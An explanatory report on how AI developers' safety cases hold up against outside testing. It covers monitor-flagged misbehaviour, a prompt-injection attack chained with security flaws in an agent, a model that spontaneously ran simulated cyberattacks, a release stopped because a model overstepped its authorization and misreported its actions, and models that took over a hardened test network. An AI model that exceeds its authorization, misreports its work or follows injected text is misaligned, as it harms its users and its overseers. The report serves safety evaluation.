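These are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but much weaker reasons to keep the number of attempts secret. Nobody could build an attack from knowing that three of 2,000 attempts succeeded. A breakdown by field is more sensitive, because it could show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. The developer could give that breakdown to a regulator immediately and publish it after fixing the weakness.

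### Outside checks

Outside testers sometimes reach less favourable conclusions than developers. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized limits. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. Less than four weeks after the card appeared, AISI published a study in which Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol did. Both results can be true, since ordinary coding gives a model fewer reasons to attack anything, but someone who had read only the card would have expected Astra to attack less often than Sol.

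Outside testers may also find more when they have time to combine small weaknesses. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and the combination succeeded about half the time.

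A developer's own tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model Astra 6.1. The company's head of safety systems said the model hadn't quite met the standard for staying within its authorization and telling users accurately what it had done. A low score on a weapons benchmark wouldn't have revealed either problem.

### When a case lapses

A safety case can become invalid even if every result in it was correct. The EU code asks developers to update their reports when they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. Its examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing time, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents, and new findings that cast doubt on the original tests.

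In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. This format makes the assessment easier to revise because readers can see which claims a new incident affects. The report also records changes to two of Anthropic's danger thresholds. A developer that changes a threshold should say whether the model would have passed the old one.

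New forms of access are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Anthropic normally limits Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards than Fable, to organizations it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biology. But Claude Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. An argument that only vetted security professionals use the model wouldn't cover those customers, so Anthropic would have to show that the product itself prevents misuse. OpenAI faced a similar change when it began using GPT-6 Astra to run always-on agents called dots, and it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card less than four weeks after release.

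A single new model can also prove evaluators' predictions wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. To solve it, a model had to take administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two had done so. The table's run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and its times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

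| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower bound of about 78% on the success rate under the same conditions. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped each run at 50 million would have recorded a failure in at least half of them.

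AISI turned off the models' safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the models can do rather than what a customer can make them do. It counts against any argument that models like these can't break into a hardened network. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical for cybersecurity, so its case for releasing them didn't depend on their failing such a test.

The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. It had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details, so the result gives little evidence about whether they could get in from outside. However, AISI thinks the models could do better with better software, a larger budget or human guidance.

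The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to review cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. The advice also matters to developers, because a safety case may assume that victims' defences will stop most attacks. If those defences no longer work as well, the same jailbreak can do more harm, and the developer has to recalculate the risk even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

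Success or failure on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes the best models. AISI plans a version with stronger isolation that tests models from both outside and inside the network. AISI also expects that open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The developer of such a model couldn't rely on the access limits and account bans that protect Astra, so it would need a different argument for release.
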